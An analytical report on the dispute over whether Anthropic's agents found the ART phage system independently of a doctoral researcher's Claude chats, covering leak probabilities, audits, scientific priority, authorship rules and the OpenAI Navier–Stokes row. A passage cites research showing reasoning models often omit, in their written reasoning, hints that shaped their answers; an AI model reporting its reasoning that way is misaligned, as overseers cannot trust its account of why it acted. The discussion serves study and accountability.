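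They are less informative about why the agent was reading that stretch of DNA. The agents could read the DNA around only a small fraction of the RTs, and one agent picked this locus because the RT was unusual. If the RT was unusual because it sat on an isolated branch of the evolutionary tree, or because there was a long gap before the next gene, then the choice came from the data. If the agent wrote only that jumbo-phage RTs looked promising, it was using prior knowledge, which could have come from a published paper, a biologist's instructions or, conceivably, Mestre's chats.

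Even a complete transcript may leave out the real reason for a model's choice. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Those hints were in the prompt, and an influence from training would be even harder for the model to report.

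### An illustrative calculation

Mestre told CNN that the two findings are essentially the same. The match adds little evidence of a leak, as the following calculation illustrates with invented numbers.

Suppose that, before hearing about the match, someone puts the probability that Mestre's data reached the search at 5%, and that an agent examining the ART locus reports the array 95% of the time if it has a leaked hint. Without a hint, suppose it still reports the array 80% of the time, because the repeats are visible there. The match is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely with a leak as without. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 95 by this ratio raises the probability of a leak from 5% to 5.9%.

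A leak could also make an agent more likely to open the locus. The table adds this step and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Chance of opening the locus with a hint | Chance without a hint | How many times likelier the match is with a leak | Probability of a leak after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.19 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 30% | 3.6 | 16% |
| 90% | 5% | 21 | 53% |

The answer depends almost entirely on how likely the agents were to open the locus unprompted, which nobody outside Anthropic can estimate well. The last row probably exaggerates the case for a leak. Many researchers use Claude for unpublished work, and if the agents had reported some other system, a different biologist might have recognised it. A large search is much more likely to turn up something that some user has already seen than to turn up ART in particular.

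Details that are not in the DNA would be much stronger evidence of a leak. If an agent had called the enzymes "jumbotrons", or had repeated a mistake from one of Mestre's drafts, coincidence would be hard to believe. If such a detail would appear in 10% of searches with a leak and one in 10,000 without one, finding it would raise the probability of a leak from the same 5% to 98%, because the match would be 1,000 times likelier with a leak. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Recul reports any such detail.

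### Checks that would decide it

The easiest check is for Mestre to establish which plan he had, when he accepted the 2025 terms, whether he had training switched on, and when he first described the repeats in a chat. Users can export their conversations, and Anthropic could confirm the dates and settings from its records. If he was on a commercial plan or had turned training off, it is very unlikely that his chats were used for training, except any with feedback or a safety flag. If training was on and the chats date from late 2025, his worry would be much more serious. His colleagues would need to check their accounts as well.

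An audit of the training data would test the denial directly. An outside auditor, bound to secrecy, could search everything Anthropic used to train Mythos 5 for sentences from the drafts and for the team's nickname. Searching for the DNA would be less useful because the sequences are public. The auditor would also have to examine data that Anthropic had generated from other data, which might not preserve the original wording. Access logs for Mestre's account would show whether any employee had opened his chats.

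Outsiders can't replace the audit by questioning the model. Researchers use membership inference attacks to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested strong versions of these attacks on language models in 2025 and found they worked only modestly well in realistic conditions.

Anthropic could also publish the full prompt, the supporting instructions and the transcripts of all 949 sessions. Readers could then check for any mention of phages or repeats before the sighting, and trace the tasks that led an agent to the locus. This would be the best test of steering and of the literature search. Finding nothing suspicious wouldn't rule out a faint influence from training, for the reason illustrated by Chen's experiment, but the record would show whether the agent had an ordinary reason to look there.

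The most direct experiment would be to repeat the search with a model trained before the chats could have had any effect. One candidate is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, before the new consumer terms. A capable model from another company would also work, provided that Mestre's team hadn't used that company's products for the same work. Because ART is now widely discussed online, the testers would have to block web access and use a model whose training ended before the announcement. They would also need to run the search many times, because one run could miss the locus by chance.

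If the older model found ART, that would show that a search can find it without Mestre's chats. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at the job. Testers could check for this by giving it the ART locus directly, among hundreds of ordinary ones. If it picked out the array there but never reached the locus in a full search, the next question would be what led Mythos 5 to open that locus.

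## Scientific credit when an AI system finds what others had seen

Even if Anthropic's agents found ART without help from anything Mestre wrote, his team could still have seen the array first. Scientists had customs for such cases long before AI, but those customs were developed for human researchers.

### Publication as the test of priority

Scientists normally credit a finding to whoever first makes it public in enough detail for others to check. This is why journals print the date they received a paper and preprint servers date every upload. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained the custom in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Once a scientist publishes a finding, anyone may use it for free, so the scientist keeps only the recognition for having been first. That recognition is the reward for sharing, and a scientist who hasn't shared a result hasn't yet earned recognition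 for it.

By this test, Anthropic has priority for ART. It announced ART on 23 September 2026, and nobody has pointed to an earlier publication that describes the array. Anthropic would still have priority even if Mestre saw the array a year or more earlier.

Unpublished work has sometimes earned a share of the credit, depending on what its author could show and when. In 1781 Henry Cavendish worked out the relationship between voltage and current, wrote it in a notebook and told nobody. Georg Ohm published the same relationship in 1827. James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's notes in 1879, but physicists still call the relationship Ohm's law.

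In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that set out natural selection, which Darwin had been working on privately for about 20 years. Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear the essay together with extracts from a manuscript Darwin had written in 1844 and a letter he had sent to an American botanist in 1857. Other people could confirm the dates, because one of those friends had read the manuscript years earlier and the botanist had the letter.

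Mestre's position is closer to Cavendish's for now, but he could improve it by releasing a dated draft, especially one that a supervisor or colleague read at the time. That would probably earn him recognition as an independent discoverer. It wouldn't give him priority, because his draft would come out after Anthropic's preprint, whereas Darwin's papers came out alongside Wallace's essay.

The contents of the draft would matter as much as its date. 张 reports that Anthropic, responding to Mestre, described Claude's particular contribution as recognising that the RTs belong to a larger system. A draft that mentioned only repeats beside one RT would not contain that finding. According to 张, Mestre sees overlap in the repeats and "related molecules", which could mean the partner protein, the array's RNAs or both.

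### Merton on simultaneous discovery

Merton thought that priority disputes are common because simultaneous discovery is common. In the early 1960s he and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases in which two or more people had independently made the same discovery. Most had two discoverers, but two had nine. In about a fifth of the cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten years or more apart.

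His explanation was that discoveries become likely once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He even argued that nearly every discovery would have had a second discoverer if the first hadn't published. He thought many apparent exceptions were cases where somebody dropped an unfinished project after reading that another person had already made the discovery.

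ART fits this account well. By 2025 the sequences were in public databases, surveys had catalogued the RTs, and biologists knew from CRISPR and TIGR-Tas that an array beside an enzyme was worth investigating. A gap of one to four years between Mestre's team and Anthropic's would not be unusual among the cases Merton collected.

In 1959, the historian Thomas Kuhn examined a dozen people usually credited with discovering the conservation of energy. He found that they had said rather different things, which looked like one discovery only to people who already knew the finished theory. The same could be true here. "Essentially the same finding" is Mestre's judgement, which nobody can check until both descriptions are public. Two groups can describe the same stretch of DNA but have different ideas about which parts belong together.

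AI agents probably make simultaneous discovery more common, because they do a lot of work on problems that few people were studying. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made a similar prediction, according to 张. He argues that existing human knowledge is enough for agents to keep making discoveries without seeing anyone's private data, and that scientists will repeatedly find that an AI made a discovery before they did.

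A researcher who comes second loses less credit than many fear. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between teams working out the structure of the same protein. The losing team's paper received about 20% fewer citations than the winner's, or about 45% of the two papers' total, and was 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal. Some journals also protect researchers who come second. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has accepted submissions that report the same finding as a rival paper if they arrive within six months of its publication.

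Mestre may lose more than these figures suggest, because Hill and Stein studied teams that had nearly finished, whereas his was still working on the enzymes. Merton noticed that when a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, the famous one gets most of the credit, which he called the Matthew effect. Mestre, a doctoral researcher, is competing with a company whose chief executive announced the result himself. The name may also affect who gets credit, since biologists will probably keep saying "ART" and few will hear of "jumbotrons".

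### Who gets the credit at Anthropic

The preprint lists six people as authors: Peter Yoon, Januka Athukoralage, Nicholas Perry, Matthew Durrant, Emmanuel Ameisen and Eric Kauderer-Abrams. Claude isn't listed, although the title, which begins "Autonomous AI agents discover", credits the discovery to AI agents.

Journal rules more or less force this arrangement. Many biology journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which requires every author to meet four conditions:

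1. The person made a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. The person drafted the paper or revised it critically.
3. The person approved the final version.
4. The person agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

An agent that found the array and wrote a report on it arguably meets the first condition and might meet the second. It can't meet the fourth, because no one can hold it responsible if the paper is wrong. In 2023 the ICMJE added an explicit rule that authors shouldn't list chatbots as co-authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took the same position that year and added that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. Opinion had changed little by the time of the dispute. Zhang reports that a review in *Frontiers in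 Genetics* on 7 October 2026 again argued that scientists should supervise their agents, disclose what the agents contributed and take responsibility for it, but shouldn't name them as authors.

Claude's absence from the list of authors is not evidence of how much of the work it did. Authorship combines credit for a contribution with responsibility for the paper, and an agent can contribute without being able to take responsibility. The six authors are responsible for the paper's claim to originality and have to answer any objection to it from Mestre.

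The ICMJE also tells authors to describe an AI's help with writing in the acknowledgements and its help with collecting or analysing data in the methods.

### The argument that Claude is an instrument

In MIT Technology Review, James O'Donnell objects to AI companies' insistence that their systems make discoveries. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, which summarises his article, he argues that the companies could instead present the systems as tools for scientists, like microscopes or supercomputers. He finds their insistence hard to reconcile with how science works, because new knowledge usually comes from people collaborating with a growing collection of tools. Asking whether Claude itself made a discovery also limits the answer to "breakthrough or bust", which overlooks the useful work of narrowing down candidates.

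He is right about the effect on the discussion. If Anthropic had announced that its biologists had found an unexplained array with Claude's help, critics would have had much less to attack, and Mestre's claim would have looked like an ordinary case of two groups working on the same thing. The announcement would also have been much weaker advertising, because an AI company wants customers to believe that its product, unlike a microscope, can decide what is worth looking at.

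The comparison with an instrument fails at the same point. A microscope shows whatever is on the slide. By Anthropic's account, as Recul reports it, the agents judged for themselves which candidates looked interesting, and an agent decided to read the DNA beside this particular RT. If a paper describes this as "we used Claude", readers will assume that a person made those choices.

Readers need this information for practical reasons. A biologist who picks a locus can explain why, and other biologists can ask whether the reason was sound. If an agent picked it, the reason has to come from the session records, and it may depend on the version of the model. Anyone repeating the search needs to know which steps would change with a different model. An agent's mistakes also differ from a person's, because hundreds of sessions running the same model can all make the same one. And if Mestre's data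 did influence the search, it most likely did so at a step that no person chose.

Anthropic can credit Claude's part in the work without calling it the discoverer. Automated surveys now detect many comets, and astronomers have a workable compromise for sharing the credit. They often name the comet after the survey or telescope, as with Comet NEOWISE in 2020, while people write the papers and answer for them. For ART, Anthropic could credit an agent running Mythos 5 with the first sighting at Anthropic, and name the people who chose the enzyme family, did the later analysis and carried out the laboratory work.

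Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can ever be correctly credited with a discovery. Duede and Friedman describe a view they call Cognitivist, on which a discoverer needs capacities that AI systems lack, such as competence, awareness of its own thinking or broad understanding. They reject this view and tie discovery to successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, not to what goes on in the discoverer's mind. If they are right, an agent that recognised an undescribed array and checked it against known systems might count as a discoverer. But people still chose the question, and according to 张, Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, told reporters that agents remain poor at asking the questions that discovery depends on.

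### The Navier–Stokes dispute

About two weeks before Anthropic announced ART, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked OpenAI much the same question. He had been working for a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down and give infinite speeds. His collaborator was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. 张 reports that Buckmaster made their progress public on 7 September 2026, with a paper on a simplified version of the problem. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the full problem, which carries a million-dollar prize.

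Buckmaster and Alpöge had developed some of their work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, Voss (2026) reports that they were concerned this work had influenced the agents' result without attribution. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

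On the day of the announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had access to the pair's results before they were public. It later said an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the proof, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarizes a report by Tom Howarth in *Science*.

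| | Navier–Stokes | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work in public | A paper, one day before OpenAI's announcement | None |
| Material given to the company's tool | Related mathematics, in Codex | Drafts and analyses, in Claude, by Mestre's account |
| Suspected route | Training, or OpenAI hearing about the method | Training or staff access; later, prior knowledge and human direction |
| Company's denial | No access before publication; recent Codex activity had no influence | No training on user transcripts; molecular biologists can't see them |
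| Can outsiders compare the two results? | Yes, as far as both sides have published | No |

Research POP points out that neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claimed to have proof. But Buckmaster's case is easier to investigate, because mathematicians can compare two proofs and see whether they share an unusual idea. A difficult theorem can have many proofs, so a shared unusual idea would be evidence that one proof influenced the other, though specialists who have read the same papers also tend to try the same methods. Two descriptions of ART would match even if neither influenced the other, because they describe the same DNA.

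The agents' search took 88 hours, so it must have started by about 5 September, before Buckmaster posted anything. His post can't have prompted the search, although an agent could have read it near the end. If his work played a part earlier, it must have reached OpenAI privately.

Both denials have weaknesses. OpenAI looked into specific accounts but cleared only "recent" activity. Live Science gives that period as the preceding two months, though the collaboration had lasted a year. Anthropic put no time limit on its denial, but no report describes it checking Mestre's account.

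Buckmaster and Alpöge have since recovered much of the credit by proving more. OpenAI's proof relies on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, but on 20 November the pair released a heavily AI-assisted proof that works without one, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog that month. The equivalent for Mestre would be to show what ART does.

### Keeping unpublished work out of commercial models

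Scientists have responded to the two disputes mostly by changing what they type into chatbots. Zhang gives two examples. Sandra Laurentino, a reproductive epigeneticist at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces the names of variables and parameters with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, who studies the psychology of hearing at the University of Auckland, forbids students from uploading protected information to commercial language models and advises them not to use the models in any part of the research.

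Mehr's rule would have removed any suspicion about Mestre's data, since there would have been no data to leak, but it wouldn't have changed who published first. Laurentino's precaution would have helped with his team's code but not with his dissertation, because an author can't edit a chapter about repeat arrays without mentioning them.

A researcher who stops using a hosted AI system loses its help. Mestre's team had relied on Claude for code and manuscripts for three years. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, although the survey came from OpenAI and covered OpenAI's own users. A researcher can keep some of the benefit by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a local computer, but Research POP notes that this takes technical resources and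 may mean fewer features.

Liao and colleagues analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. When the scientists were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. These chats are sensitive because they contain the ideas that a competitor would most like to see.

A company could learn from such messages without training a model on them or reading any one person's chats. Howarth's report describes how analysis of many conversations might show which problems are attracting attention or where a group seems close to a result. Perhaps a few dozen people in the world work on unusual bacterial RTs, so a cluster of chats about them could stand out, while one team's chats would be hard to notice in a large field. The report presents this as a possible route of exposure, and there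 is no evidence that it contributed to either dispute.

Data can also get out through theft or carelessness. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained fake passwords and unique web links that nobody else should have known. Outsiders opened the links and used some of the passwords. The test is better evidence about the services' security than about the risk to Mestre, because criminals look for passwords automatically and have little use for phage biology.

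David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, warned that even scientists who avoid AI systems can't be sure their information is safe, according to 张. For example, a grant reviewer who pastes a confidential application into a chatbot exposes another scientist's idea. The Wellcome Trust and other funders have banned this.

### University guidance

Some institutions had rules about unpublished data well before September 2026. Harvard told its staff in 2023 not to enter confidential data, including non-public research data, into publicly available AI tools. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on generative AI in research advise scientists not to upload unpublished work unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse it.

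A rule like Harvard's would have kept Mestre's drafts off a personal account if his university had adopted and enforced it. The university would then need to pay for an alternative, usually a commercial plan whose contract excludes training, because a ban without an approved tool mostly encourages people to use their own accounts quietly. Research POP also cautions that a contract can forbid training and still allow the provider to keep chats, review them or analyse them with names removed, so someone at the university has to read all the terms.

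### Provenance records

The weakest point in Mestre's case is the lack of a public, dated document, which would also have been the easiest to fix. Research POP recommends that researchers keep their own records of when they developed an idea, outside the AI provider's platform. The Open Science Framework, a free repository, lets researchers record an idea without disclosing it, by registering a dated document and keeping it private for up to four years.

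Another method is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it produces the same code. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676 when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which he explained two years later.

A registered draft from September 2025 would have settled whether the team knew about the repeats by then. Registration is free and takes a few minutes. It would prove only that they had seen the repeats, though, and many scientists would hesitate to reward a finding kept secret. If researchers could claim priority with sealed files, they would have less reason to publish, and other people would waste time rediscovering things. A short preprint would have given Mestre priority outright, but every competitor could have learned from it where to look before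 his team had finished.

### Disclosing prompts and agent records

*Nature* argued in an editorial on 16 September, a week before the ART announcement, that AI companies should work with scientists on a reliable and transparent way to assign credit. According to 张, the editorial called for independent verification, more openness about the research process and proper acknowledgement of earlier work. Voss reports that 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal published an open letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

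For ART, openness would mean releasing the prompt and the session records with the preprint, so that readers needn't rely on Anthropic's description of them. This would show competitors how the company runs its agents, and that knowledge may be worth more to it than ART is. The records also contain about as much text as 950 long novels, so reviewers would have to search them by computer.

### Asking specialists before claiming novelty

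Anthropic could have learned of Mestre's claim before the announcement by asking him. He was an obvious person to consult about unusual bacterial RTs because of his 2020 and 2022 surveys, as was Seth Shipman because of his work on retrons. The company did consult Feng Zhang, but one reviewer can only report what he knows. Anthropic could not have searched its users' chats for earlier sightings without breaking its promise about who can read them.

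A few phone calls might have led Anthropic to drop the phrase "appears to be the first to notice", or to mention in the preprint that another group had seen the array. The two groups might have agreed to publish at the same time, as competing laboratories sometimes do.

A specialist who hears about a finding can rush to publish it first. Scientists usually guard against this by asking for confidentiality or describing the result only vaguely. Consulting a specialist this way might have delayed the announcement by a few weeks. Mestre would have had to trust Anthropic as well, since he would have revealed how far along his team was by confirming that he knew about the array.
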